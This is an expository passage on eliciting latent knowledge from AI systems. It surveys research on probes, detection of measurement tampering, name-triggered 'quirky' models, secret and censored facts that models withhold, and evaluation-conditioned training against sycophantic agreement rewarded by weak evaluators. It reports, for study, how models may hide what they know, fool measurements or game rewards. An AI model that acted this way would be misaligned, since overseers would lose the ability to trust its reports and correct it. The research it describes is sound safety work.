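When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula, often just a weighted sum, that researchers fit to activations to estimate something, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can reveal information that doesn't appear in the model's output. But researchers usually have to train it on questions whose answers they know, so they face the same doubt about harder questions.

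*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in computer code. Each short program starts with a list containing a diamond, which a "protector" and a "robber" then act on. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list. In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and alters the other two checks, and the robber takes the diamond. All three measurements then wrongly indicate that the diamond is there.

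The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, using 5,000 easy programs without tampering and 20,000 harder ones. A tenth of the harder programs were fakes like this one, but the training data didn't show which. They then tried to turn the model into a detector of fakes. They scored each detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it rates a random genuine case above a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

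One method used failed tampering to look for successful tampering. When the three measurements disagree, somebody has probably tampered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases, then looked for the same signs in programs where all the measurements agreed. This can work only if successful tampering leaves traces similar to those of failed tampering.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On ordinary programming tasks, where a fake was a faulty function that passed all its tests, no method came close to a detector trained on the correct answers. These tests have much the same structure as the original problem, but the researchers planted the tampering themselves, and the model didn't choose any of the actions.

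In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, when "Bob" appears in an addition problem, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it agrees that 25 + 14 = 49. The researchers made 96 such models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

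They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes would have an AUROC of about 0.53, and one that followed Alice's knowledge about 0.87. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, so it recovered

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76 per cent

of the difference, or 75 per cent by the researchers' unrounded figures. When the questions weren't harder than the training ones, the best kind recovered 89 per cent. Another method flagged cases in which the activations looked unusual, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

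The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer instead of the truth. Alice's questions can't reveal this problem because the model's answers to them are true. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that carried enough information, and this rule worked well for their models. But they had trained the correct answers into the models, and the false answers followed simple rules triggered by a name, a trigger that a human simulator would not have.

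### Models that withhold facts

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. But a secret planted for an experiment may be unusually easy to find.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose developers had trained them to withhold facts. Chinese language models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information.

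The researchers wrote 90 questions about censored topics and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They asked each question ten times and counted the facts that appeared in the combined answers. One small Qwen model produced 26 per cent of the facts. After the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects, it produced 73 per cent, so it must already have had the additional facts.

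Some methods seem to have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. The models became more truthful when the researchers put 16 questions and answers before the new question, even when those were random chats. Methods like these also worked on much larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers.

The censored models were surprisingly good at spotting their own falsehoods. When a model was shown its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. When asked to confess, the small model did so more often after true answers than after false ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) takes a related approach by training an alternative persona within the model that has access to the model's internal states.

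These are good results for detecting facts that a model has learned to suppress. But people already knew those facts, and the models had learned them from human writing. A human simulator doesn't suppress the truth about the diamond, because it answers by calculating what people would think. Methods that weaken a model's censorship may therefore have no effect on a human simulator.

### Describing a better evaluator

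Harris and colleagues tried to change what a model learns from a poor evaluator. In *evaluation-conditioned training*, each training example comes with a description of its evaluator. Developers then use the finished model with a description of a much better evaluator. In the vault example, they might train the reporter with labels such as "the evaluator has one camera" and "the evaluator has three cameras", then use it with the label "the evaluator knows where the diamond is".

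One experiment trained a model on politically slanted writing, with labels that described the slant. The researchers then used the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. As scored by another AI model, the trained model treated opposing political requests even-handedly 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. The score before this training was 82 per cent, so the labels undid less than half of the decline.

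In the other experiment, a user proposed an answer to a simple sum and the model had to say whether it was correct. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward of s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and correcting it always earned 1. The label indicated how large s was. The researchers then tested the model with a label meaning that s was zero, outside the training range. On average, the model agreed with 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent without labels, but results varied widely between runs. The method worked in six of the nine runs and failed in three.

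The sums were a fairly easy test of whether a model can imagine a better evaluator. In half of the training range, s was below 1 and correcting the user already earned more reward than agreeing, so the model only had to keep doing what it did for low values of s. A model trained without labels couldn't tell high values from low ones, and since s averaged 1, its expected reward would be the same for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it.

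The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in the prize round, having a model learn from a series of increasingly careful evaluators. It objected that the model might learn to imitate a still more careful evaluator who could also be fooled. A reporter given the label "knows where the diamond is" might translate what the predictor has inferred or simulate a person with a hundred cameras. Harris and colleagues accept that a model may disregard a description of an evaluator it has never encountered. They also accept that the descriptions may be inaccurate, but argue that describing flawed feedback accurately is easier than giving perfect feedback.

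### Does the predictor know?

All these methods assume that the information is somewhere in the system. Christiano and colleagues infer this from the predictor's success. They reason that it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show after the tampering without having information about the tampering.

That inference is weaker than it seems. If the predictor has learned that the camera's picture freezes after a certain command, it can predict the rest of the video perfectly without working out whether the robbers took the diamond, because a frozen picture looks the same either way. *ELK Thought Dump* compares the predictor with theoretical systems in which knowledge means the ability to predict observations, and whose hypotheses nobody can inspect.

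An honest reporter could still be useful. The predictor must have some information about the freezing, so the reporter could reveal that the camera no longer shows what is happening in the room. The owner could reject the plan for that reason alone. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to cases like this, in which the system correctly predicts the effects of an event and then denies that the event happened.

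The owner could also ask for a prediction that depends on the missing fact, such as what a guard will find when opening the vault in the morning. If that prediction changes when the diamond's location changes, the system must be tracking the location somehow. But a plan that leaves a good enough fake would fool the guard too.

### Concepts that don't match

A predictor may also have the relevant information in a form that doesn't correspond to any human concept. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules, and some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. One predictor could calculate every cell separately, and another could follow the gliders. The first would have all the information needed to count the gliders but might have no representation of a glider.

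A powerful predictor might similarly describe the vault without any variable for the objects people care about, such as diamonds and robbers. Christiano and colleagues reached this difficulty by imagining that people adopted whichever Bayes net best predicted the video. They hope the right translation would be obvious once someone found it, but they want a procedure for recognising it that would work for any net.

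Another concern, from logic, is that the same sentences can be true under many different interpretations. A reporter rewarded only for matching people's answers could attach the word "diamond" to anything in the predictor that makes those answers true.

Training on more questions removes the accidental matches. Suppose the predictor has a million internal yes-or-no features, each of which has an even chance of matching any given answer. After ten questions, the expected number that still match by chance is

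1,000,000 / 2^10 ≈ 977

The chance that a feature matches the answers to 40 questions by luck is less than one in a million. But a feature that means "the camera shows a diamond" doesn't match by luck, and it will fit all 1,000 easy questions. A reporter that can combine features freely could also make up a new interpretation for each question. Every answer would then be "true" of the predictor under some interpretation, and the owner would learn nothing about the diamond.

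To rule this out, researchers have to examine how the predictor works. They could change the feature that supposedly represents the diamond and see whether the predicted video changes as it should, or track how the feature develops during training. A reporter could learn from these researchers' interpretations, though it would also copy any mistakes they made consistently.

### When the system doesn't know either

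Sometimes nobody, including the AI system, has worked out the consequences. The world models that guardrails rely on miss many risky actions, so even a perfectly honest report from one of them would miss the same actions.

Ignorance can also be partial. Suppose the AI system that wrote the folder-clearing script knows that 97 per cent of such folders hold only a cache, but hasn't looked inside this one. If the engineer asks whether this folder holds only a cache, the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition is yes, because the system considers that most probable. But an engineer who acts on that answer makes the bet that loses £290.30 on average.

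Friedl and colleagues point out that a question can instead ask for a probability, and that honesty would then need a different definition. The engineer needs the probability for this decision, because "97 per cent" gives a reason to open the folder before running the script and a plain "yes" doesn't.
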